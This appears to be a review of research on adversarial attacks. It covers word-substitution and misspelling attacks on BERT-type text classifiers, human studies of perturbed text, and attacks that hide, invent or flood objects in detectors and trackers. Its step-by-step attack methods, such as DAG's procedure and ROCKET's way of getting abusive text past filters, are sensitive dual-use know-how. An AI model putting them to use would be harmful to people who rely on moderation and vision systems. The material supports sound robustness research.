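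Whether the classifier made a mistake therefore depends on how people read the altered text. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers use automatic proxies instead, such as the similarity between sentence vectors. Papers that propose an attack often add a small human check. For instance, *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) reports that people found its altered texts hard to recognize. But *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) counted only two participants in such checks for TextFooler, three for BERT-Attack and six for PWWS.

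### Does the meaning survive?

Morris and colleagues distinguish four constraints that an altered text may have to meet and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- **Semantics:** the text must keep its meaning, so "a winter's day" is not allowed.
- **Grammaticality:** the change must not add errors such as "Shall I compares thee".
- **Overlap:** the characters must stay close to the original, which rules out heavy misspelling such as "conpp$haaare".
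- **Non-suspicion:** readers must not suspect a change. "Am I gonna compare thee" fails because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

The constraints that matter depend on the attacker. Someone trying to get a plagiarized essay past a checker needs good grammar. People who download a pirated PDF may not care that someone altered it to get past a filter.

To test the first constraint, Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, next to the originals. Ten workers rated each pair on the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers set the threshold for preserved meaning at an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those from the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. In a check with grammar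 software, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals.

The wording of the question affects the result. People asked how "similar" two sentences are tend to give high ratings when the sentences share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Earlier studies often asked about similarity, which may explain some of their more favourable results.

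Morris and colleagues then used human ratings of word pairs and whole texts to choose stricter limits. Their modified attack, TFAdjusted, searches in the same way as TextFooler but requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences. It also rejects any text in which the grammar checker finds a new error. These are the results against BERT:

| Dataset | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TFAdjusted | ASR, TextFooler | ASR, TFAdjusted |
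|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity made the most difference. Without it, TFAdjusted's ASR on MR rose to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence limit and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

BERT is harder to fool with good synonyms than TextFooler's ASR suggests. But TFAdjusted's strict limits probably make BERT look too robust, because they also reject some acceptable swaps. TextFooler flipped the label of one review by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". That is a reasonable synonym, but TFAdjusted failed on the same review. Other swaps deserved to be rejected, such as changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". TFAdjusted also replaces only single words, so its low ASR doesn't show that BERT would withstand careful paraphrases.

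In the same study, Morris and colleagues explain why TextFooler had seemed stronger than the genetic attack. They report that TextFooler accepts substitute words with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack requires at least 0.75. Jin and colleagues, who designed TextFooler, give its threshold as 0.7 instead. Either threshold for TextFooler is looser than the genetic attack's, so TextFooler had more substitutes to choose from.

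On MR, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's greedy search when both had to obey the same limits. Under TextFooler's limits, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and the greedy search on 91.1%. Under the strict limits, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. The genetic search needed about 42 times as many queries under TextFooler's limits and 160 times as many under the strict ones. TextFooler's apparent lead therefore came from its looser limits.

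### Would readers still give the same label?

Preserving the meaning of a text is a stricter requirement than preserving its label. Changing "ride" to "motorbike" can spoil the meaning of a sentence without making it more negative. Researchers can check whether a sentiment classifier has made a mistake just by asking people whether the altered review is positive or negative.

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 adults, recruited through LinkedIn, university networks and a crowdsourcing site, to judge adversarial text. They used nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to alter film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant labelled five altered and five original texts, and never saw two versions of the same text.

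Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of adversarial examples in a different class from the original. But participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the errors. The average also hides large differences between attacks:

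| Attack | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| PSO (particle swarm) | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA (a faster genetic attack) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov (greedy synonym search) | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
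| IGA (another genetic attack) | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Readers identified the original sentiment of text altered by BAE or CLARE little better than by guessing, which would be right half the time with two possible labels. Both attacks use a BERT-type model to fill in masked words, and an antonym can fit the gap while reversing the meaning. This probably explains why they preserved meaning worst but aroused less suspicion than most of the other attacks.

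People gave TextFooler's texts the original label almost as often as they did unaltered texts. This is compatible with the low scores for preserving meaning in the study by Morris and colleagues, because a review can lose much of its sense and still be recognizably positive. Most of TextFooler's successes on these reviews therefore count as mistakes by the sentiment classifier, but far fewer would be useful to an attacker who needs to preserve a particular message.

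### Attacks written by people

People might choose better synonyms than algorithms do. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues had 43 crowd workers attack a RoBERTa classifier by hand. The workers could replace words in an IMDB review but not add or delete any. After each change they saw the classifier's new confidence, and coloured highlights showed which words influenced it most.

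In the study by Mozes and colleagues, workers fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews when they could ignore meaning and grammar. When they had to preserve both, they succeeded on 48.8% of 170 reviews, compared with 99.4% for TextFooler on the same reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment of the results, and 58% of the workers' successful texts kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. Multiplying the two rates gives a valid adversarial example for roughly 28% of reviews when people made the changes and 92% when TextFooler did. These figures are approximate because the analysis left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating. Among the texts that kept their sentiment, the researchers found no significant difference in naturalness between the workers' and TextFooler's.

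People used far fewer queries than TextFooler, averaging 10.9 per valid example compared with 515, but their count leaves out the queries needed to produce the coloured highlights. For a long review, those could easily outnumber the queries that were counted.

TextFooler's 93% may be partly due to the length of IMDB reviews, since reversing the meaning of one sentence doesn't necessarily change the sentiment of a long review. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", but the raters still gave the text the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of the review was clearly negative.

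### Human filtering in AdvGLUE

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used human judgement to select altered texts for a benchmark called AdvGLUE. One of its five tasks is classifying the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. The other four involve pairs of texts, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

The attacks targeted BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. A text passed the first, automatic stage only if it fooled all three. Word-level attacks could change at most 15% of the words, and attacks on whole sentences were limited to the texts most similar to the originals. Five crowd workers who had passed a training test then labelled each remaining text, which entered the benchmark if at least four of them chose the original label. On the sentiment task, TextFooler's attack success rate was 95.4% before the two stages and 9.0% after them.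 No attack had a success rate of 11% or more on any task after both stages.

Annotators rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the adversarial texts they read in Wang and colleagues' study, under a strict rule that some unaltered texts might also fail. Between 30% and 40% failed because the annotators disagreed with each other, and another 20% to 30% because the majority chose a different label. These figures don't support the paper's stronger claim that around 90% of the adversarial examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators as well. Automatic filtering had already removed 60% to 80% of the texts before anyone read them, because they didn't transfer to other models or had too many changed words. A text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can still be valid.

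Wang and colleagues found that annotators agreed more about the sentiment of text altered with misspellings than of text altered with synonyms. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Before filtering, kappa was 0.50 for TextBugger, which they used to make typos, and 0.20 for TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms.

The texts that passed both stages also fooled models that had not been used to select them. ELECTRA, another BERT-type model, averaged 93.2 on the ordinary benchmark and 41.7 on AdvGLUE. Part of this drop comes from difficult sentences that people wrote or built from templates, which AdvGLUE also includes. On the sentiment task, where most of the texts came from automatic attacks, ELECTRA's accuracy was 58.6%. Valid adversarial examples are therefore rarer than reported success rates suggest, but they can transfer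 between models.

### Do readers notice the changes?

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked participants whether a person had written each text or a computer had altered it. Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. Morris and colleagues had found nearly the same rates among workers for TextFooler on MR, 57.0% and 18.6%.

When participants in the larger study suspected an altered text, they identified 45% of the changed words on average. They were most suspicious of texts that made little sense, suspecting 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear and 25.5% of those they rated very clear.

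Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers were less suspicious of texts with grammar errors, but they may have misread their own table. The questionnaire included the question "Does the text respect grammar rules?" Participants suspected 73.0% of the altered texts for which the answer was "no" and 44.6% of those for which it was "yes". If those labels refer to the question as printed, readers were more suspicious of texts with grammar errors, as one would expect.

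Participants were also more suspicious of texts with larger edits. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled small and large edits about equally, with up to 40% of the words changed. TextFooler's edits are usually smaller than many of these, so its ordinary output might attract less suspicion than the 61.5% in the table.

A later study found a much smaller difference between altered and original texts. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, asked crowd workers to rate film review sentences from 1 (certainly human, with no alteration) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). Altered sentences averaged 2.42 and originals 2.05. Altered sentences received a 4 or 5 in 27% of ratings, compared with 17% for originals. TextFooler's sentences averaged 2.24, which wasn't significantly different from the originals, while BAE's averaged 2.68. Dyrmishi and colleagues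 had instead found TextFooler's texts more suspicious than BAE's.

Tonni and colleagues suggest that their results come closer to the earlier ones if every rating above 1 counts as suspicion. Readers then suspect 71% of altered sentences but also 61% of originals, so the gap is still only 10 percentage points, compared with 39 in the earlier study. Part of the difference may come from the earlier questionnaire, which asked about grammar and clarity just before alteration and so may have encouraged closer reading. That questionnaire also deliberately included many heavily edited texts.

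Warning readers didn't help them tell altered sentences from originals. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told workers that most of the sentences were altered. The average rating rose to 2.64 for altered sentences and 2.42 for originals, and the gap between them shrank.

Individual judgements also varied a lot. Of the 315 sentences that three workers rated in the main survey, only 43 got the same score from all three. A sentence that seems odd to one reader may seem normal to another, and an attacker who can send a message to thousands of people doesn't need to convince all of them.

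### Do the changes have to go unnoticed?

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers have required adversarial changes to be imperceptible when many attackers don't need them to be. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past a filter and still offend the reader, who may notice a misspelling without spoiling the attack. In one crude sentence about a toaster, the word-substitution attack PWWS replaced "toaster" with "wassailer" and "place" with "topographic", which destroyed the meaning. An abuser could instead put a space inside the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end.

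They turned such tricks into an attack called ROCKET, which needs only the classifier's final label. It first adds distracting words that are common in harmless texts. It then picks words at random and inserts a space or a symbol, or deletes, swaps or replaces a letter, until the label changes or it reaches a limit. They tested ROCKET and older attacks on BERT classifiers for abuse, spam, misinformation and other security tasks, again revealing only the label. People scored whether the altered texts still conveyed the attacker's message, on a scale where 2 means that all of them did:

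| Attack | ASR, abusive tweets | Message kept, abuse | Message kept, disinformation | ASR, Enron spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 0.87 | 1.71 | 0.1% |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 0.94 | 1.27 | 0.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.4% |
| DeepWordBug (stronger setting) | 85.4% | 1.03 | 2.00 | 0.0% |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 1.98 | 1.78 | 6.5% |

For abuse, these results strongly support Chen and colleagues. ROCKET fooled the classifier on most tweets with about 19 queries each, and its texts almost always remained abusive. BERT-Attack also fooled the classifier on more than half the tweets, but its texts usually lost the abusive message. Measuring only the ASR would have missed this difference. Word replacement isn't always so destructive, though, since on disinformation (here, fake product reviews) TextFooler scored nearly as well as ROCKET.

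The argument has much less support for spam. ROCKET got only 6.5% of Enron spam and 1.1% of spam from a second dataset past the classifier, and every other attack did worse on Enron. DeepWordBug had earlier been far more effective on Enron emails, but it was attacking an older model and had access to that model's output scores. These experiments don't show that crude edits would get spam past a BERT filter, even if spammers don't need to write naturally.

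Chen and colleagues also concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent. Tonni and colleagues make the same point about phishing emails and fake reviews, which have to be believed as well as understood. Standard security advice is to look for errors in suspicious emails, so a misspelling that gets past the filter may warn the recipient. Fluency can also help misinformation. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* gives the example of a false alarm about radioactive dust "approaching" after a fire at a power plant. An attacker might change the word to "coming" to get past a content filter, and the warning would still sound natural.

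Ratings of film reviews can't show how much unnatural wording would make a phishing email less effective. The raters knew that a computer had altered some of the texts and were looking for signs of it, whereas someone who receives a phishing email may be in a hurry and have no reason to suspect anything. The studies measured what people thought of a text, not whether they would trust it, click on a link or send money.

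Film reviews are also an unusually easy case for attackers. They are often informal, so an odd phrase may not stand out as it would in a letter from a bank. Because there are only two sentiment labels, a review can lose most of its details and still keep its label. A fake bank letter with the wrong account number, or a news story that names the wrong country, would be useless to some attackers even if every reader put it in the right category.

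Most of this evidence concerns attacks that change individual words or letters. Researchers have begun to test newer methods on more relevant material. *Q-FAKER* (2025), for example, uses Chen and colleagues' security datasets to test a method that generates adversarial text without querying the target. People would probably find rewrites by language models less suspicious than substitutions such as "motorbike" or "wassailer", but a fluent rewrite can hide a change in meaning, as some of GPT-4o's hedged rewrites of political claims may have done. Raters would have to compare the two versions closely, or check each against the evidence, to decide whether a fact-checking system had made a mistake.

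## Digital experiments on object detectors

An attacker who edits an image file can use barely visible pixel changes against an object detector, just as against an image classifier. Hiding a pedestrian is difficult because the detector still reports one if even a single candidate box survives.

### Dense Adversary Generation

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). It treats each candidate box as a separate classification problem and attacks all of them at once. Against Faster R-CNN it works like this:

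1. Collect the candidate boxes that overlap a real object (with an IoU above 0.1) and give that object's class a confidence above 0.1.
2. Assign each box a wrong class. DAG shuffles the list of classes once per image, so every box on a dog might get the target "train".
3. Find the boxes that the detector still classifies correctly. For each, compute the gradient of the wrong class's raw score minus the correct class's raw score, and add up these gradients.
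4. Scale the sum so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, and add it to the image.
5. Repeat from step 3 until no box has the correct class, or for at most 150 rounds.

The quantity that DAG lowers is

Σₙ [score of box n's correct class − score of box n's wrong class].

Suppose one box scores 4 for "dog" and 1 for "train", and another scores 2 for "dog" and 3 for "train". The differences are 3 and −1, so the sum is 2. The second box is already misclassified, so only the first contributes to the next step. Xie and colleagues mention that this saves computation. Leaving out the second box also stops the attack from lowering the sum by making that box more wrong while the first stays right.

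DAG can guarantee errors only on the boxes it collected at the start. Faster R-CNN normally passes on about 300 proposals per image, but the altered image produces a different set. Xie and colleagues found that the detector could still classify these new proposals correctly, so they raised the IoU threshold for non-maximum suppression (NMS), which prunes overlapping proposals, from 0.7 to 0.9. This left about 3,000 proposals. For boxes 100 pixels wide, a threshold of 0.7 removes duplicates shifted sideways by up to 17 pixels, while 0.9 removes only those within 5 pixels. With the denser set, almost any box the detector might propose later lies within a few pixels of one that DAG has already attacked.

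On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, DAG cut the mAP of one Faster R-CNN from 69.14% to 5.92%. It took 41 rounds on average. The changes had a root-mean-square size of about 0.4 brightness levels per pixel, so saving the altered images as ordinary 8-bit files might remove part of the changes.

Xie and colleagues also shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image. This kept the same numbers but moved them to different places, and mAP fell only to 68.68%. The detector can therefore cope with noise of that strength, and the harm from the unshuffled perturbation depends on how its changes are arranged. The same was true of the image classifiers that withstood much larger random noise.

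### Hiding, inventing, mislabelling and misplacing

DAG changes the labels of boxes. A detector also decides whether a box contains anything and where its edges lie, and an attacker can target each decision. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, built three attacks on the loss that developers use to train a detector, which adds up errors in objectness, location and class. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the model's weights. TOG holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels, with PGD steps, towards a false answer:

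- To hide objects, it lowers the loss for an empty list, as if the correct answer were that the image contains nothing.
- To invent objects, it raises the loss for the detector's original answer. Nearly all candidate boxes are empty, so this mostly means raising objectness scores where there is nothing.
- To mislabel objects, it lowers the loss for a list with the original boxes and wrong classes. The wrong class can be the one the detector considers least likely or the runner-up.

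A companion paper, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), uses only the objectness part of the loss in attacks that hide objects or invent false ones, because that part largely determines whether the detector reports an object.

Chow and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels and ten steps per image. The table gives mAP in percent:

| Detector and dataset | No attack | Hide | Invent | Mislabel as least likely class | Mislabel as runner-up |
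|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, PASCAL VOC | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| SSD512, PASCAL VOC | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 54.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 7.0 |

All the attacks work when the attacker has the model's parameters. SSD, another one-stage detector, resists attacks that hide objects somewhat better than attacks that mislabel them. This may be because it has no separate objectness score, so the attacker has to raise the "background" class score for each box. mAP is a poor measure of the consequences, though, because it falls about as much when a detector mistakes a van for a lorry as when it misses the van altogether.

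TOG also has a universal version, a single perturbation that can be added to any image to hide objects. Preparing one for a smaller YOLOv3 took 8 hours, but adding it to a new image took about a thousandth of a second, compared with 0.37 seconds to compute a fresh hiding attack. The universal version is weaker, leaving YOLOv3 with an mAP of 14.2% on PASCAL VOC and SSD512 with 46.2%. Chow and colleagues call it a black-box attack because the attacker needs no access to the detector when using it. However, they computed each perturbation on the same detector they attacked, so the figures don't measure how well the attack works on an unknown model.

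An attacker can also try to move a box until it no longer overlaps the object enough to count as a correct detection. Recent attacks usually include location in a combined loss instead of testing it alone. For example, *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) adds together the losses for location, objectness and class, and changes only pixels inside the boxes that the detector currently reports. The attack runs the detector again after each step to update the boxes, and stops when it has fooled the detector often enough or reached a chosen amount of distortion.

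Pham and colleagues tested attacks on detectors including YOLOv8 and one based on Swin, a transformer. The highest success rates they report are 100% with access to the model and 98% without it. They measure distortion as one minus the correlation between the original and altered images. Making a whole image brighter or raising its contrast leaves the correlation at 1, so the measured distortion is zero even if anyone can see the change.

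### Daedalus: boxes too small to suppress

An attacker does not need to invent objects one at a time if they can stop the detector from deleting its own duplicates. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) does this by shrinking the boxes. If two boxes are 100 pixels wide and one is shifted 20 pixels to the right, NMS would normally delete one of them. If the attack shrinks both to a width of 10 pixels around their centres, they no longer touch, and NMS keeps both.

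For every box of the chosen classes, Daedalus lowers

(confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)².

The first term pushes the box's confidence towards 1 so that it passes the detector's threshold, and the second shrinks the box. Wang and colleagues also tried lowering the IoU of every pair of boxes directly. This took longer and succeeded less often at high strengths, since YOLOv3 outputs 10,647 boxes, which form millions of pairs.

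Daedalus raised the share of false boxes in YOLOv3's output to as much as 99.9%. The detector's mAP on COCO images fell from 45–59%, depending on the NMS threshold, to at most 17.8%, and it was zero at all but the lowest attack strengths. Wang and colleagues tested only 10 images at each strength, plus 100 images at each of two strengths, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the effect is far too large to be due to chance. Even the fastest version of the attack took about 22 minutes per image.

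Soft-NMS, which lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, didn't help in a small test. Like standard NMS, it depends on boxes overlapping, and the shrunken boxes don't overlap.

Wang and colleagues then optimized one image against YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet together, and it flooded all three with false detections. They had found that 54.9% of 1,696 object-detection projects on GitHub used one of these designs, and concluded that such an image could break that share of projects. They didn't attack the projects themselves. Many projects load the same published weights, but a project that retrains its detector has a different model, which the image might not break. Wang and colleagues also made posters of the perturbation to put in front of a camera.

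### Phantom Sponges: making NMS slow

Processing a large number of boxes also takes time. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) presents a universal perturbation meant to slow YOLO down in this way while leaving most of the real detections in place, so that nobody notices the attack from the output.

Its loss has three parts. The first raises the confidence of rejected candidates, but only up to the threshold of 0.25, since a box that reaches NMS adds processing time whatever its confidence. The second shrinks the boxes, as Daedalus does, so that NMS deletes fewer of them in each round. The third rewards boxes that match the detector's original detections.

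When no boxes overlap, NMS compares the first box with all the others, the second with all that remain, and so on. For n boxes that makes

(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

comparisons. With 100 boxes there are 4,950, and with 13,800 there are about 95 million. Shapira and colleagues describe the growth as factorial, but it is quadratic, as the sum shows.

On 500 street scenes, the perturbation increased the total processing time per image by 45%, and YOLOv5 still found 77% of the objects it had found before. Creating extra boxes conflicts with preserving the original detections. With more weight on extra boxes, NMS processed 13,800 candidates, but only 56% of the original objects were still detected. With all the weight on extra boxes, NMS processed 19,200 candidates, and 18% of the objects were still detected. In a video test, the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 per second, a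 much larger slowdown than 45%. Random coloured noise of the same strength didn't slow the detector at all.

How much this matters depends on the hardware. *Overload* (2023), which presents another attack of this kind, notes that NMS takes negligible time on a powerful graphics processor, but its running time becomes critical on small devices.

*Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis and colleagues, 2025) re-tested Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and a successor to Phantom Sponges on 15 YOLO models, and found that such attacks have "very limited negative effects" in realistic deployments. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the perturbations didn't transfer between YOLO versions or even between sizes of the same version. A universal perturbation made for one set of driving images also failed on another.

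Newer YOLO versions also limit the damage because they pass fewer boxes to NMS. The maximum is 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8, which cuts the worst-case number of comparisons to about a tenth. With NMS on a CPU, attacks on YOLOv5 could cause a two-second delay, while those on YOLOv8 stayed below half a second. On a GPU, the models can't supply enough boxes to cause a delay of even 100 milliseconds. The GPU conclusion comes from timing NMS on artificial boxes rather than from running each attack on each device.

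One proposed remedy, limiting the number of boxes the detector may report, gives only partial protection. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the limit from 300 to 10, which cut the boxes reported under attack from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that this limit applies after NMS. It therefore protects whatever uses the boxes next, but NMS still has to process every candidate.

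### What is left when there is no NMS

Two of these attacks, Daedalus and Phantom Sponges, target NMS, so their mechanisms do not apply to a detector without it. Daedalus shrinks boxes to evade the overlap test in NMS, and Phantom Sponges overloads NMS to slow the detector down. Attacks that hide, invent or mislabel objects still apply, because they act on the scores themselves.

*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested the slowdown on three detectors that don't need NMS: YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, a fast DETR-type detector. The two YOLO models evaluate 8,400 candidates per image and RT-DETR evaluates 300, whatever the image shows. Under attack, the detectors took between 0.99 and 1.01 times as long as without the attack.

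The detectors did, however, report objects that weren't there. In one street scene, a perturbation of at most 8 brightness levels raised the number of detections from 7 to 40. In a car, detections go to a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame by comparing every new detection with every object it is already tracking. Ten detections and ten tracked objects require 100 comparisons, while forty of each require 1,600. False objects also stay in the tracker's memory for a while, so the number of comparisons can grow over several frames. TrackFlood's loss rewards false boxes that lie far apart, since the tracker may merge close ones.

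A universal perturbation limited to 8 levels multiplied the combined running time of the detector and a common tracker by 1.47 for YOLOv10, 1.18 for YOLO26 and 1.09 for RT-DETR, and none of them missed the deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame. At 32 levels, YOLOv10 with the same tracker took 6.9 times as long and missed 62% of its deadlines. With a slower tracker, it missed all of them. An attacker who needs the change to stay invisible can therefore cause a measurable delay but, on this evidence, not a dangerous one.

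Gu and colleagues also compared the perturbation with random noise of the same strength. The average number of detections was 7.5 on clean images, 7.3 and 7.7 with two kinds of noise, and 10.5 under attack. This result agrees with DAG's shuffling test, although the comparison with noise covered only six frames. Limiting the number of boxes sent to the tracker largely restored its speed but also dropped some real objects.

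### Attacks that only query the detector

An attacker without access to the detector's parameters has to learn from the boxes it returns, which give less information than a classifier's probabilities. For each box returned, non-maximum suppression (NMS) has removed the lower-scoring boxes that overlap it. When the attacker lowers the confidence of the visible box, one of these hidden boxes takes its place, so the query seems to have had almost no effect.

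The Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack, which Liang, Wu and colleagues published in 2021, changes whole rectangles of the image to disrupt neighbouring candidate detections as well as the visible one. It flips the perturbation inside a rectangle, queries the detector, and keeps the change if it helps the attack. To save queries, it works on several rectangles at once and concentrates on the outlines of objects, where white-box attacks also make most of their changes.

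An attacker can also learn from how long a detector takes to run. The NMS step takes longer when there are more candidate boxes, so the running time reveals something about boxes that never appear in the output. Biton and colleagues use this signal to improve hard-label attacks, according to the survey by Gu and colleagues. A detector with a fixed running time would not leak this information.

### Transfer depends on the backbone

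Instead of querying the target detector, an attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate. DAG's results showed early on that the attack's success depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. A perturbation computed on one Faster R-CNN cut the mAP of a second, with the same architecture but more training data, from 61.07% to 22.15%. The same perturbation cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone (the network that turns the image into features) only from 69.14% to 66.01%.

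Xie and colleagues also attacked semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image. Their perturbations transferred better between models with the same type of backbone than between models that performed the same task. A perturbation made for a segmentation model cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with the same type of backbone from 68.88% to 56.33%. A perturbation made for another Faster R-CNN with a different backbone cut it only to 66.63%.

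Adding perturbations improved the transfer. The sum of two perturbations, computed on Faster R-CNNs with different backbones, lowered an unrelated detector's mAP from 78.06% to 67.25%, more than either did alone. The sum is also larger than either perturbation, but shuffling it left mAP at 77.71%, so size alone doesn't explain the drop.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the comparison with newer models. They took six detectors and five models for instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately, and attacked each model with 40 steps of PGD on 1,000 street scenes. They then tested every model on every set of altered images. These are the results for the perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone:

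| Model tested | Backbone | Task | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (the surrogate itself) | ResNet-50 | Detection | 30.2 | 0.2 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | Detection | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | Detection | 30.3 | 7.5 |
| RetinaNet | PVT (transformer) | Detection | 29.8 | 12.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin (transformer) | Detection | 31.8 | 17.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | Segmentation | 19.8 | 1.5 |
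| Mask2Former | Swin (transformer) | Segmentation | 21.0 | 9.4 |

When RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN had the same backbone, the perturbation transferred from one to the other with almost no loss of effect, even though RetinaNet is a one-stage detector and Faster R-CNN a two-stage one. Faster R-CNN kept just over half of its mAP with a Swin backbone, but only a quarter with ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. Attackers therefore have a good surrogate for a detector built on a popular public backbone, even if the rest of the model is secret.

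Transfer was much stronger here than in DAG's experiments, where changing the backbone stopped almost all transfer. The larger perturbations probably explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels, twice TOG's limit, while DAG's changes averaged less than one level.

Chen and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on perturbations not always transferring between models. It runs a detector and a segmentation model on the same image and raises an alarm if the objects they find don't match. With the best pairs of models, it distinguished altered from clean images almost perfectly. But each perturbation in this test targeted only one of the two models. DAG's experiments suggest that an adaptive attacker could target both, since a single perturbation made by summing four others reduced the scores of two detectors and two segmentation models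 to between 4.5% and 5.9%. The attacker would also have to make the two models' wrong outputs match, which Chen and colleagues didn't test.

### Transformers and text prompts

Perturbations computed on ResNet surrogates transferred less well to detectors with transformer backbones, but these backbones gave little protection against an attacker who had the model's parameters. When Chen and colleagues computed the perturbation on the model itself, Faster R-CNN with Swin fell from 31.8% to 1.5% and RetinaNet with PVT from 29.8% to 0.04%. Perturbations computed on Swin also transferred poorly to the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN, leaving it at 18.4%.

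RT-DETR uses a transformer differently, to produce its final list of objects. Of the three detectors in TrackFlood, it was the hardest to flood when a street was nearly empty, because its number of predictions is fixed at 300. But in crowded scenes, it reported more boxes than the others even before the attack. Its tracker also slowed down the most there, taking 2.2 times as long as normal, so neither design is safer in general.

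All these detectors choose from a fixed list of classes. Others, such as Grounding DINO, look for whatever a text prompt describes and score each box by how well it matches the words. An attacker can lower that score the way DAG lowers a class score. However, a perturbation computed for the prompt "person" might not work when the user types "pedestrian" or "man with a bicycle". The attacker would have to average the loss over likely prompts, as EOT averages over camera views. An attacker who can edit the prompt can also attack the detector with misspellings and synonyms. The results for detectors with fixed classes don't show how difficult either attack would be.

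### Patches made for image classifiers

Transfer can also fail because the attacker prepared for the wrong kind of output. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, digitally pasted ten ready-made adversarial patches into images from COCO. Other researchers had optimized these patches to fool three image classifiers. Kumar and Agarwal then added random noise to the patched images and measured the mAP of five detectors:

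| Detector | Clean | Patch | Patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 |

The patches alone had little effect on Faster R-CNN, which lost about 9% of its mAP, whereas a ResNet-50 image classifier lost 26% of its accuracy under the same patches. This makes sense because a classifier gives one label to the whole picture, and a conspicuous patch can outweigh everything else in it. In a detector, the patch has to affect the boxes on objects elsewhere in the scene. Some of the detector's loss may not be adversarial, since a plain grey patch would also cover parts of objects.

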